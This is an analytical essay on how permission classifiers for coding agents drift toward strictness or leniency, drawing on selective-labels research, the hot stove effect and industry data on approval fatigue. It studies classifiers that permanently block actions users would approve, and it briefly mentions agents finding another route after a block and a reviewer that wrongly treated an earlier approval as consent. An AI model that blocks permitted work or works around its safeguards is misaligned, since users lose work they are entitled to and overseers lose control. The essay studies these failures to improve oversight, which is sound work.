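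Their remedy is to treat the call workers' near-unanimous dismissal as the true answer where the chance of investigation is below 5%, and to add it to the training data. This corrected much of the error on the altered data but made little difference on the real data. The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, which is often sensible for experienced call workers. It is little help for a deferring classifier, because no expert looked at the cases missing from its log and the only decisions available to copy are the classifier's own.

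### Strict people, lenient models

When the classifier chooses what to ask about using only features that it also learns from, the user's private knowledge makes the answers harder to predict but does not bias their average. Letting people choose which cases enter the record can bias it, because they act on things that no feature captures. A judge may act on how a defendant behaves in court. A developer who knows that a particular script is harmless may write a rule that always allows it, and approvals of that script then disappear from the log.

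Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, prove that in a common situation a model trained on a harsh decision-maker's record turns out lenient, which they call bias reversal. Many people expect such a model to be harsh too, an idea often summed up as "bias in, bias out".

Take a loan officer and a group of applicants whose files look identical. Half of them are reliable, with a 90% chance of repaying, and the other half are shaky, with a 50% chance. The officer can tell them apart in an interview, but nothing from the interview goes into the data. A lenient officer accepts everyone. A strict officer accepts only the reliable half. What a model learns about applicants with this file depends on what its designer trains it to predict:

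| What the model predicts | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among accepted applicants | 70% | 90% |
| The officer's decision, among all applicants | 100% accepted | 50% accepted |
| Repayment, with every refusal counted as a default | 70% | 45% |

In the top row, the officer's strictness raises the model's estimates. The few borrowers the strict officer approves repay so well that the model gives everybody with the same file a 90% chance of repaying, which is right for the reliable half and far too high for the other half. In the other two rows, the officer's strictness makes the model stricter too, as people commonly expect.

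Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches, where bias adds people to the record. Officers who are prejudiced against Black pedestrians search them on weaker grounds, so a smaller share of those searches turn up contraband. A model trained on the search results then rates Black pedestrians as less risky, and the effect grows with the prejudice. The proof uses the fact that lowering the threshold for entering a group lowers the group's average. It requires that labels exist only for the people searched, that bias works like a shifted threshold, and that officers have information the model lacks.

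They illustrated the result with records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They deleted some of the real searches to imitate different degrees of bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the model. As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black pedestrians landed in the top half of predicted risk, but more did when the models were trained to predict the search decision itself. Because the bias was artificial, the exercise demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure what any real police model learned.

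Most permission systems belong in the middle row because they learn to predict the person's decision. A strict user gets a strict classifier, as should happen when a system learns a preference. Systems that predict harm can belong in the top or bottom row, depending on how their designers record the cases that nobody let through. A system that counts every blocked payment as fraud, for example, belongs in the bottom row.

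### Filling in the missing answers

People who learn from their own decisions face the same gaps. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin and colleagues propose that people fill in an unseen outcome with the one they expected, and then remember it much as if they had seen it. On this account, someone who rejects a job applicant and never hears of them again counts the case as another correct rejection.

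In the experiment reported in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), 64 people used four numerical clues to judge whether companies would make a profit. Half of the companies were profitable. One group practised on 120 companies and learned every result, while the other practised on 240 and learned the results only for the companies they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more without feedback. The first group selected 52% of these companies, close to the true share, and the second selected 33%. A model in which people count every rejection as correct predicted 34% for the second group.

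The second group had become stricter, although nothing in the task justified it. But Elwin, Juslin and colleagues also report that selective feedback did not impair performance, so choosing fewer companies does not necessarily mean choosing worse overall.

Ghaffarzadegan built a simulation to show how the strictness could develop. A simulated person accepts anything above a threshold and, after each mistake they notice, moves the threshold slightly toward the case they got wrong. If the threshold is 0.50 and an accepted case at 1.00 turns out badly, the threshold might move a fiftieth of the distance, to 0.51. With full feedback, the person also learns about good cases they wrongly rejected and lowers the threshold again. A person who assumes that every rejection was right never notices those mistakes, so the threshold only moves up. Someone who assumed that every rejection was wrong would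 tend to lower it. The simulation reproduced the 33% selection rate across a range of settings for skill, confidence and speed of learning, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

The effect also depends on how common good cases are. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, ran a similar experiment in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were good. People who got feedback only on their acceptances accepted fewer cases than people with full feedback when half or more of the cases were good. When only 20% were good, they reached about the same acceptance rate, but more slowly. The results partly supported the idea that people fill in the missing outcomes. In the laboratory study *Endogenous sample selection* (2018), almost no one fully corrected for selection, but many used rules of thumb that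 partly corrected for it.

A classifier does the same thing if its designers record its verdicts as though people had given them. In the example of 10,000 actions, counting the 9,000 unasked actions as approved gives an approval rate of 96%. This is slightly above the true 95.1% because it counts as approved 90 actions that users would have refused, so the error is toward leniency. Counting blocked actions as refused pushes the classifier toward strictness. If it blocks 100 actions and users would have approved 30 of them, its training data will contain 100 refusals that no user made, and 30 of them will be wrong.

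## How a mistaken block becomes permanent

A classifier can become too strict even if its designers never count its own verdicts as human answers. A few unlucky human answers early on are enough if the system stops asking about an action once it starts blocking it.

### Two denials at the start

Suppose a user approves 70% of a coding agent's requests to install a software package. The decision depends on things the classifier has no feature for, such as whether the user has heard of the package, so it cannot predict any single answer. It can only estimate the approval rate, which it does with the formula

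(approvals + 1) / (answers + 2)

This amounts to starting with one imaginary approval and one imaginary denial. The classifier blocks when the estimate is below 0.3, allows when it is 0.9 or more, and asks in between. Since the true rate is 0.7, the classifier should always ask.

| Answers so far | Estimate | Decision | Chance of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | ask | |
| One denial | 0.33 | ask | 30% |
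| Two denials | 0.25 | block | 9% |
| One approval in the first two answers, then denials up to the fifth | 0.29 | block | 1.1% |
| Eight approvals | 0.90 | allow | 5.8% |

If the user happens to deny the first two requests, the estimate falls to 0.25 and the classifier blocks the third. A blocked request produces no answer, so the estimate stays at 0.25 and the classifier blocks every later request, including the seven in ten the user would have approved. With the slower route in the fourth row included, the classifier will have permanently blocked 10.1% of such kinds of action by the fifth answer. The figure never rises much above 10.2%, however long the system runs, because after many answers a few denials can't lower the estimate enough to trigger a block.

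The opposite mistake takes eight approvals in a row. The classifier then installs packages without asking, although the user would have refused three in ten of them. But the user can notice an installed package, and if they object to one, the estimate falls to 9/11, or 0.82, and the classifier starts asking again. A single complaint about a blocked package would also make it start asking again, since one approval after two denials raises the estimate to 0.40, but the user can only complain if they know that the classifier blocked something.

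Suppose there are a hundred kinds of action, each with a 70% approval rate. On the first day, the classifier asks about all of them. Some weeks later, it blocks about ten. The user's wishes, the actions and the thresholds have not changed, so chance alone has produced this conservative drift.

How often a mistaken block becomes permanent depends on the user's true approval rate for that kind of action. The classifier permanently blocks about 1% of the kinds of action that the user approves 90% of the time, and about 35% of those that the user approves half the time. It never blocks anything the user always approves.

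These figures assume that the user's approval rate stays the same. Ou expects people to start a project cautiously and relax later, which would make a mistaken block more likely. If the user approves 40% of the first few requests and 70% after that, the chance of two opening denials is 36% instead of 9%. The classifier would then keep blocking requests that the user would by then usually approve.

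### Which errors last

In general, errors persist on whichever side produces no feedback. For the same example, the next table shows what happens in the long run to kinds of action with a 70% approval rate, assuming users correct the mistakes they see.

| What the user sees | Blocked for good | Allowed for good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions only | 10.2% | 0% | too strict |
| Blocked actions only | 0% | 6.4% | too lenient |
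| Neither | 10.2% | 6.4% | both errors stay |
| Both | 0% | 0% | both errors get corrected |

Lending and apple tasting belong in the first row. A permission system that reports every block but runs allowed actions silently belongs in the second.

In the third row, the thresholds determine which error is more common. The starting estimate of 0.50 is two denials away from a block and eight approvals away from an automatic allow, so permanent blocks outnumber permanent allows. If the block threshold were 0.1, a permanent block would take at least nine denials in a row. That would happen to about one in 50,000 of these kinds of action, and nearly all the lasting errors would be mistaken allows.

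Most real systems fall between the rows because users see some of the classifier's decisions. Suppose the user notices one blocked installation in twenty and complains if they would have approved it. A mistaken block then lasts for about 29 requests on average. A mistaken allow lasts for about 67, even if the user notices allowed installations just as often, because the user objects to only three installations in ten.

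### Two designs for coding agents

Hedwig, the coding agent with learned check-ins, asks about low-scoring actions instead of blocking them. If it becomes too strict, it asks more often and so gets more answers. In the package example, a classifier built this way would keep asking after two unlucky denials, and its estimate would rise back toward 0.7.

Hedwig gets less feedback about the actions it approves. The highest-scoring ones appear only in a summary at the end of the session, where developers may well miss a mistake. When Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers, 13 named subtle bugs that get past review as a leading concern.

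Two features of the design partly make up for this. Hedwig runs the project's tests on approved changes, and earlier test failures help determine an action's score. Developers can also withdraw trust from a whole topic. If they revoke it for the project's programming interfaces, Hedwig checks in with them about all future changes to those interfaces, whatever its record of approvals. But tests don't catch working code that the developer didn't want, and a developer has to notice a problem before withdrawing trust.

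So if Hedwig's errors persist, they should mostly be lenient. This is a prediction from the design, because Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig only on invented histories and did not determine how its rate of check-ins would change over long use.

Ou's Gaussian-process design does block. Ou expected questions inside the ask band to be the most informative, because the answers there are least certain, and tested this on the simulated supervisor. One version of the system asked questions inside the ask band and judged 76.5% of cases correctly. Another asked the same number of questions about randomly chosen actions and judged 78.4% correctly.

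A gap of two points could easily be noise, given how much the results varied between runs. Ou then repeated the comparison with and without the supervisor's abrupt change of mind halfway through:

| Simulated supervisor | Questions inside the ask band | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes abruptly | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| No abrupt change | 80.6% | 83.9% |

Random questions did at least as well both times, and Ou puts more weight on that than on the size of the gaps. Ou explains the result by the same mechanism as in the package example. Once the system is confident about a group of actions, the group "leaves the ask band and is never re-probed". A wrong estimate then stays wrong, and the system doesn't detect changes in the supervisor's tolerance. Random questions are sometimes about actions in these groups, and the answers correct the estimates.

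The test doesn't show that the system became too strict. A group can leave the ask band by becoming confidently allowed or confidently blocked, and Ou reports a single accuracy figure for both. The abrupt change in the simulation also resets the supervisor's trust, which would turn some confidently allowed actions into false allows. Neither allowed nor blocked actions produce answers, so the design belongs in the "neither" row of the table.

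Ou's system gradually forgets, because old answers count for less over time. Ou points out that this doesn't in itself produce new questions, but it should eventually reopen some old ones. In the earlier example, a user denies the database command DROP once, which lowers its estimated chance of approval to 0.33 and blocks it. As that denial fades, the estimate rises back toward its starting value of 0.50. The setting *λ* controls how fast this happens. By the formula for similarity in time, the estimate passes the block threshold of 0.40 after about half of *λ*, and the system then asks about DROP again. A block based on many denials takes longer to expire. In the simulation, forgetting was evidently not enough to give the ask band an advantage over random questions.

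Faster forgetting would reopen blocks sooner, but it would also discard approvals. With an allow threshold of 0.95, an action that had only just qualified for automatic approval would lose it almost at once, and the user would have to answer the same questions again.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study organisations and human judgement described this trap long before coding agents had permission systems. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from a cat that burned itself on a hot stove and would never again jump on one, even a cold one, as Fujikawa recounts in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. A learner that repeats what has worked and avoids what has not will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

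Denrell and March show that the bias is against risky options and new ones. The package example shows both effects. Only a kind of action that gets mixed answers can mislead the classifier, and almost nine in ten of the permanent blocks come from the first two answers, when the action is still new.

They also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but means staying longer with options that are truly bad. The package classifier would learn more slowly if it started with two imaginary approvals and two imaginary denials, making its estimate (approvals + 2)/(answers + 4). It would then take three opening denials to block the action, and the chance of that is 2.7% instead of 9%. But the user would have to answer one more question about each action they always refuse, and the classifier would need 16 straight approvals instead of eight before it stopped asking about an action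 they always accept.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias appears even if a bad first impression only makes the learner observe an option less, rather than avoid it completely. In one example, a learner observes two payoffs from an option with a true average payoff of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two is positive, the learner observes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all the observed payoffs is then −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative 58.7% of the time.

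Early bad luck lasts longer than early good luck because the learner makes fewer observations afterwards to correct it. If a learner's first two payoffs average +1 and its next ten average zero, its overall average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If another learner's first two payoffs average −1 and it makes only one more observation, worth zero, its average is still −2/3.

A coding agent may react to denials of an action by proposing it less often. The user then gets fewer chances to approve the action, even if the system never blocks it. No one appears to have measured how strong this effect is in practice.

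Denrell also proves the reverse, that a learner's averages come out too high if it makes more observations after a bad first impression. Hedwig works roughly this way, since it asks about actions with low scores and lets those with high scores run. The proof doesn't apply directly, because Hedwig uses logistic regression rather than a simple average, but it suggests a bias toward leniency, as the table does. Either bias shrinks as observations accumulate, so it can't shrink once a block has cut them off entirely.

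The problem persists even for a Bayesian learner, which starts with the correct distribution of values and updates it by the rules of probability. Denrell shows that such learners' beliefs are right on average, even when first impressions determine how much they go on to observe, but that most learners still end up with beliefs below the average. In a version of the same example, 53.4% of Bayesian learners believed the option was worse than zero, and 57.7% did when the payoffs were noisier, although only half of the options really were. The average stayed correct because the pessimists had made fewer observations, so their beliefs tended to be less extreme than the optimists'.

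The formula in the package example gives the Bayesian estimate if all approval rates from 0% to 100% are equally common among kinds of action. Users would then approve, on average, 25% of requests for the kinds of action whose first two requests are denied, which matches the estimate. But about a third of those kinds would have a true approval rate above 0.3, high enough that the classifier should be asking about them. Because it blocks them all, it can't find out which ones they are.

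### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, used a computer game called BeanFest to observe the effect in people. In the first experiment, 88 students tried to survive in a world containing only beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added ten units of energy and eating a bad one removed ten. Every turn also used one unit, and a player whose energy reached zero died. Players received five cents for each unit left at the end.

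Players saw each of the 36 beans three times. No simple rule separated the good beans from the bad, so players had to learn which combinations of shape and speckles were safe. They learned what a bean did only if they ate it.

Afterwards, players sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback. They correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they had met in the game, but only 61% of the good ones. Guessing would have given 50%. The specific beans can't explain the difference, because half of the players had a version with the good and bad beans swapped. Players who mistook a good bean for a bad one left it alone and never discovered the mistake. The record of what players ate fits this explanation. As the game went on, they ate fewer and fewer bad beans but did not eat more good ones.

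The players' errors also spread to beans they had never seen. Across the experiments, Fazio and colleagues found that resemblance to a known bad bean influenced players more than resemblance to a known good one. Similarly, in a permission system, a past denial of DROP would influence a decision about TRUNCATE more than a past approval of a similar command.

People may pay more attention to bad experiences, which would produce a similar gap without any missing feedback. To rule this out, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues gave the task to a small neural network, which has no such tendency unless someone builds it in (*Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*, 2003). When the network received feedback on every bean, it learned to separate good from bad perfectly. When it received feedback only on the beans it ate, it still recognised the bad ones but missed some good ones.

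A second study separated the part of the network that judged beans from the part that chose whether to eat them. It then made the network eat more often than its judgements alone would have, even when it had plenty of energy. This removed the gap between good and bad beans. Unlike the people who seem to count every rejection as correct, the network never filled in an outcome it had not seen, so missing feedback is enough by itself to produce the pattern.

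A learner can also fall into the trap by ignoring a useful distinction. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports simulations and an experiment in which people's habit of attending to only some features led to a similar bias. A permission classifier could make the same mistake if it learned to block package installations in general when the user objected only to packages from unfamiliar sources. Because it would also block packages from familiar sources, it would never receive the approvals that could correct it.

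### When becoming stricter is rational

A learner may be right to accept fewer cases over time. Besides its immediate result, accepting a doubtful case early on helps the learner decide how to treat similar cases later, because it sees the outcome. This benefit shrinks as the learner becomes more certain, so it makes sense to be lenient at first and stricter later.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) proves this for a simple kind of lending. All applicants look the same and have the same unknown chance of repaying. A repaid loan earns 1 − *c*, a default costs *c*, and a refusal earns nothing and reveals nothing. If the lender knew the chance of repayment, it would lend whenever that chance was above *c*. Because the lender doesn't know, it estimates the chance and updates the estimate after each loan. It also discounts the future, so each loan counts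 for a little less than the one before.

The best policy is to lend as long as the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, which starts below *c* and rises toward it as the lender sees more outcomes. An estimate of 0.7 may therefore justify a loan when it is based on a handful of borrowers, but a refusal when it is based on hundreds. Wei notes that this treats applicants unequally, since early ones can get loans on estimates that would lead to refusal later.

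The early leniency can be large. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the lender starts with no information, so it estimates the chance of repayment at 0.5. The first loan then loses 0.3 on average. The lender can still gain on average by stopping at the first default among its first ten borrowers and, if all ten repay, lending indefinitely. The chance that all ten repay is one in eleven, and the estimated repayment rate is then about 92%. If each loan counts for 1% less than the one before, the early loans lose about 0.33 in expectation and the later ones earn about 0.96. This policy is therefore well worth following, and the best policy must be at least as good.

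By contrast, a less patient lender, for whom each loan counts for 10% less than the one before, should never lend. The first loan still loses 0.3, and even if it revealed the exact repayment rate, that knowledge would be worth only 0.18. The lender will therefore never find out whether the applicants are excellent.

A permanent refusal can be rational. Wei proves that the optimal lender permanently stops lending once its estimate falls below the current threshold. This result depends on the lender discounting future returns. If it cares only about its average return over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of lending, because any temporary cost of learning eventually becomes negligible.

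A classifier that followed Wei's policy would correctly become more conservative, so a rising block rate does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

That justification does not apply to the package classifier. It uses the same threshold of 0.3 for an estimate from two answers as for one from two hundred, so it is no more lenient toward new kinds of action than toward familiar ones. The lender can learn only by risking money on a loan, but the classifier can ask the user, which takes some attention and risks nothing if the user answers carefully.

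We can check whether another question is worthwhile by assigning losses that match the classifier's thresholds: 1 for a false block, 3 for a false allow and 0.3 for a question. After two denials the estimate is 0.25, so blocking the next request has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.30 for asking. For that request alone, blocking is better by 0.05.

But there is a 25% chance that the user says yes. The estimate would then rise to 0.40, and the classifier would ask about later requests, at a loss of 0.30 each, instead of blocking them at an expected loss of 0.40. Asking the third question therefore reduces the expected loss on each later request by 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. It is worth asking if the agent will want to install packages more than twice again, as it will in most software projects.

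The case for asking weakens quickly with each further denial. After a third, by the same calculation, asking again would lose an extra 0.10 on the next question and save an average of less than 0.007 on each later request, so the agent would have to make more than 15 further requests to justify asking. A classifier that waited for that third denial before it stopped asking would cut the chance of an immediate run of denials leading to a permanent block from 9% to 2.7%.

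## Permission prompts and what people's answers mean

The package classifier treats every answer as the user's considered view. But people who see many permission prompts often start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. A system that learns from such approvals becomes more lenient, the opposite of conservative drift.

### How often people approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts. Giri and Raina report that Kiro's users approved 97.1% in a sample week. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is routine. Claude Code's users object more often to its plans, rejecting 39% of them. A rejected plan may only need a small change, though, and commands that carry out an agreed plan should meet fewer objections.

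Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

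Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although part of it may be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers' approval of about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start is harder to attribute to fatigue. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because the code wasn't theirs. The log doesn't distinguish these reasons from fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues also blame both fatigue and lack of expertise when Codex users approve commands they don't fully understand.

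Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those run by the classifier. A language model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical, but some users had evidently approved harmful actions they didn't want.

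All of these are the companies' own data on their own products. Both companies published them while promoting a feature that replaces most prompts, so they had a reason to emphasise how badly prompts work.

### What fatigue does to a classifier

Suppose the user in the package example, who would approve 70% of installations after reading the request, now reads only one prompt in five and approves the rest.

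| | Reads every prompt | Reads one prompt in five |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the log | 70% | 94% |
| Chance that the first two answers are denials, which triggers a block | 9% | 0.4% |
| Chance that the first eight answers are approvals, which triggers an automatic allow | 5.8% | 61% |

The unlucky starts that caused most of the permanent blocks now almost never happen. Instead, the estimate approaches 0.94, above the allow threshold of 0.9, so in nearly every case the classifier will end up installing packages without asking, although the user would refuse three in ten of them.

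Nobody could detect this from the log alone, because a careful user who approves 94% of installations would produce the same record. If a designer assumed that everyone reads one prompt in five and multiplied the denial rate by five, the result would be right for the tired user, but the classifier would treat the careful user as someone who refuses 30% of packages.

In this example, the user has read every prompt they denied but only about 15% of those they approved, so a denial is much better evidence of what they want. A denial also has a much larger effect on most learners. Under Hedwig's update rule, when the predicted chance of approval is 0.97, a denial moves the weights 32 times as far as an approval. In the package classifier, one denial at the start raises the number of approvals needed for an automatic allow from 8 to 17.

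Such a large effect can do harm if the system is wrong about the reason for the denial. A developer may refuse a command because it is dangerous, because they prefer another approach, or because they want to look at something first. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one command in a hundred is dangerous and that users refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, and 3% of the harmless ones. Only about 4% of their denials would then be for dangerous commands. A classifier that treated denials as labels for danger would mostly learn to block harmless commands.

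Fatigue with permission prompts makes a learner more lenient on average, but the few remaining denials can make it suddenly strict about whatever they concern.

### Rules in place of answers

Many users write rules so that they no longer have to answer permission prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed all commands beginning with "python".

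A broad permission rule is poor evidence that the user would approve any one action it covers. Someone who allows Python so that the agent can run tests has not considered a Python script that deletes a database. For this reason, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules while its classifier is on. When Kiro returns to the user after repeated blocks, it has them specify how far their answer extends: they can allow once, deny once, create an allow rule or create a deny rule.

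Rules and similar settings also change whose answers reach the log. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and in Kiro's sample week 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an Anthropic study, that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. The remaining answers therefore come disproportionately from newcomers and cautious people. A single classifier trained on everybody's answers would tend to be too strict for the people who no longer answer, which would work against the effect of fatigue.

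### How coding agents use the answers

None of the companies behind Claude Code, Kiro, Codex and the code editor Cursor says in its published accounts that it retrains its reviewer on users' approvals and denials. The reviewers rely mainly on rules that users write and on written policies, which the developers check against test cases.

Claude Code's classifier follows fixed instructions with three editable sections, where users can define what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. By default, it trusts little beyond the project the user is working on, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. It usually becomes more lenient as users add entries.

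Users can also correct individual blocks. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a list of recently denied actions, from which the user can select one for the agent to retry. If the classifier has blocked several actions and the user has never described their environment, Claude Code offers to draft the missing entries. It bases the draft on the project's files and on the hosts, storage locations and commands from recent sessions. The user can accept or discard the draft only as a whole. Unlike in the package example, repeated blocks here lead Claude Code to ask the user a new question.

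Codex treats a user's correction much more narrowly. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its reviewer, explains that a user can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one exact action for a single retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still deny the action if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Because the approval doesn't apply to later actions, a hasty one can't loosen the system, but the reviewer may also repeat a false block that the user has already corrected. For requests that keep recurring, OpenAI advises users to change the permissions themselves, for example by allowing the command "cargo test", which runs a project's tests.

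*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor's developers tested their classifier on labelled examples. They took roughly 12 hours of the company's own coding sessions, removed duplicates of common actions and ended up with 6,122 labelled rows. They added synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, which rarely occurs in normal use. Whenever they changed the policy's categories, they had to relabel or rebuild the examples to avoid testing the classifier against an outdated policy. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that the policy or prompt was too vague.

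The finished classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent often finds another way to proceed, as in Claude Code and Codex, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, according to Gomes and McPeak.

People's answers still influence some of these systems through the tests. To measure the Codex reviewer's usability, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on requests that users had approved, and it allowed 99.1% of them. This is a sensible check for false blocks if the users read what they approved. If they didn't, some of the 0.9% it blocked may be dangerous requests that it was right to stop. If users had wrongly approved one request in a hundred, a perfect reviewer would score only 99%, and developers who tried to raise that score would make the reviewer worse. OpenAI guards against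 this by testing separately on synthetic dangerous actions.

Anthropic drew its test set of 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier's 17% miss rate therefore applies to dangerous actions that people recognise, at least in hindsight.

No automatic retraining connects users' answers to these reviewers, so the feedback loop in the package example can't form by itself. A reviewer may be too strict from the start, but its own blocks don't make it stricter. It changes over time only if developers revise the policy or replace the underlying model, or if users edit their settings. Approvals can still loosen a reviewer within a single session, as when Claude Code's classifier wrongly treated an earlier approval as consent to a similar but dangerous action.

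### A phone that learned from its owner

Earlier researchers built permission systems that learned from people's answers, mostly for phones. Since 2015, Android has asked the user for permission the first time an app requests a type of data, such as location, and has applied that answer to the app's later requests.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, looked for a better way to handle permissions by recording how 131 people used their phones over an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone randomly selected a recent request for sensitive data, favouring common kinds of request, and asked whether the user would have allowed it. The answer did not affect the app. Participants said they would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests they judged.

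Slightly more than half of the participants refused either less than 10% or more than 90% of the requests. Wijesekera and colleagues call these people "Defaulters". The others tended to consider the situation, such as whether the app was visible on the screen. By this definition, anyone who approves 97% of a coding agent's prompts is a Defaulter. A classifier can predict such a person's answers very accurately without learning anything about which commands are dangerous.

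After training on other people's data and 12 answers from each user, the classifier predicted users' later answers with a median accuracy of 96.8%. Android's rule of repeating the first answer was about 85% accurate. The classifier had low confidence in at least one decision for ten of the 131 participants, and its median accuracy for those ten was 60%. More questions might not have helped, because these people may have answered at random or considered things the phone didn't record. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest asking such users fewer questions and accepting more mistakes.

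The classifier's training data contained equal numbers of approvals and denials, to avoid favouring either answer. This made little difference when 60% of the answers were denials, but it would matter a great deal for a coding agent whose users approve 97% of prompts. Each denial would count as much as 32 approvals, and unless the designer corrected for this, an action users approve 99% of the time would score only 0.75. With an allow threshold of 0.95, the system would keep asking about anything users approve less than 99.8% of the time. Uncorrected balancing would therefore make the system stricter in a single step, without any feedback loop.

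Wijesekera and colleagues also simulated a version that updated after each answer, and it reached 93.8% accuracy. But the phone chose the questions at random, so the data included answers about requests that a confident classifier would never ask about. The simulation can't show what happens when the classifier chooses its own questions.

### When refusals have consequences

A second study, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018), put the classifier on phones lent to 37 people for a week and enforced their refusals. Where possible, the phones gave apps harmless substitute data to keep them from crashing. An app that requested the microphone, for example, might get a recording of whale song.

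These participants refused only 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the earlier study. Wijesekera and colleagues expected a fall because refusing could now stop an app from working properly. That may not explain the whole difference, because the second study also recruited different people and covered more kinds of data. But in *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) also found that people refused only 16% of real Android prompts. A classifier trained on what people say they would refuse could therefore be too strict for what they refuse in practice.

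The phones in the second study started with a classifier trained on the earlier participants' hypothetical answers. Most of its errors were false allows, so it was not too strict overall, but it still denied about 10% of all requests for sensitive data, or more than 2,000 a day per participant. In *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, a later summary, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues call the system "significantly more restrictive" than Android's default. They intended it to be more restrictive from the start, so this is not evidence of drift.

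The study does show how quickly a learning system can stop asking questions. Each participant gave 12 answers to train the classifier. After that, the phone was supposed to ask whenever the classifier was unsure, but it asked only four participants, once each. In all other cases, the classifier was confident enough to decide without asking.

The classifier's confidence was partly misplaced. To measure its accuracy, Wijesekera and colleagues kept sending randomly triggered prompts, in effect an audit sample, and collected 640 answers from the 31 participants whose phones had worked properly. Median accuracy was 90%, so the classifier was wrong about one decision in ten for a typical participant. The researchers could not have discovered this from the prompts the classifier itself triggered, which produced only four answers.

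The classifier didn't learn from the participants' own corrections either, though these included some of the clearest evidence of its false blocks. Fifteen people opened a settings page where they could review its decisions, and together they made 169 changes. The phone applied these changes as fixed rules but didn't train the classifier on them, because it couldn't determine which circumstances the user had in mind.

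Participants refused 20% of requests during training and 26% afterwards, whereas approval fatigue should have lowered the refusal rate. They saw at most four prompts a day, and only three of the 37 said the prompts annoyed them. The phone selected requests differently in the two periods, which could explain the increase. Even so, approval fatigue doesn't seem inevitable when prompts are rare.

People may also misunderstand how long their answers last. About a third of the participants didn't know that Android applies a first answer to all later requests of the same kind, and many of them thought it covered only that session or that one request.

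### Chrome's quieter prompts

Chrome had the opposite problem to coding agents, because users rarely said yes to its most common prompt, which asks whether a website may send them notifications. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021), in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, analysed more than 800 million responses from March 2020. Users granted only 10% of requests on desktop and 21% on Android.

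How often people refused depended heavily on the design of the prompt. On a desktop, where people could keep browsing without answering, the average user denied 15% of requests and ignored or dismissed 73%. On Android, where the prompt blocked browsing until the user responded, the average user denied 54%.

Chrome then introduced a quiet prompt, a small icon or bar that tells users notifications are blocked and lets them turn notifications on. In an experiment with more than 40 million users, half could get the quiet prompt in certain situations, while the others always got the ordinary one. On Android, the average denial rate was 38.5% in the first group and 56.1% in the second. The first group ignored more prompts (20% compared with 4%) but granted almost as many requests (19.1% compared with 20.1%). Many denials of the ordinary prompt evidently came from people who just wanted it to go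 away.

A hurried user tends to choose whichever answer lets them get on with what they were doing. With a coding agent that answer is yes, because the agent waits until it has permission, while on a website it is often no. A system that treats hurried answers as preferences will become too lenient in coding agents and too strict on websites.

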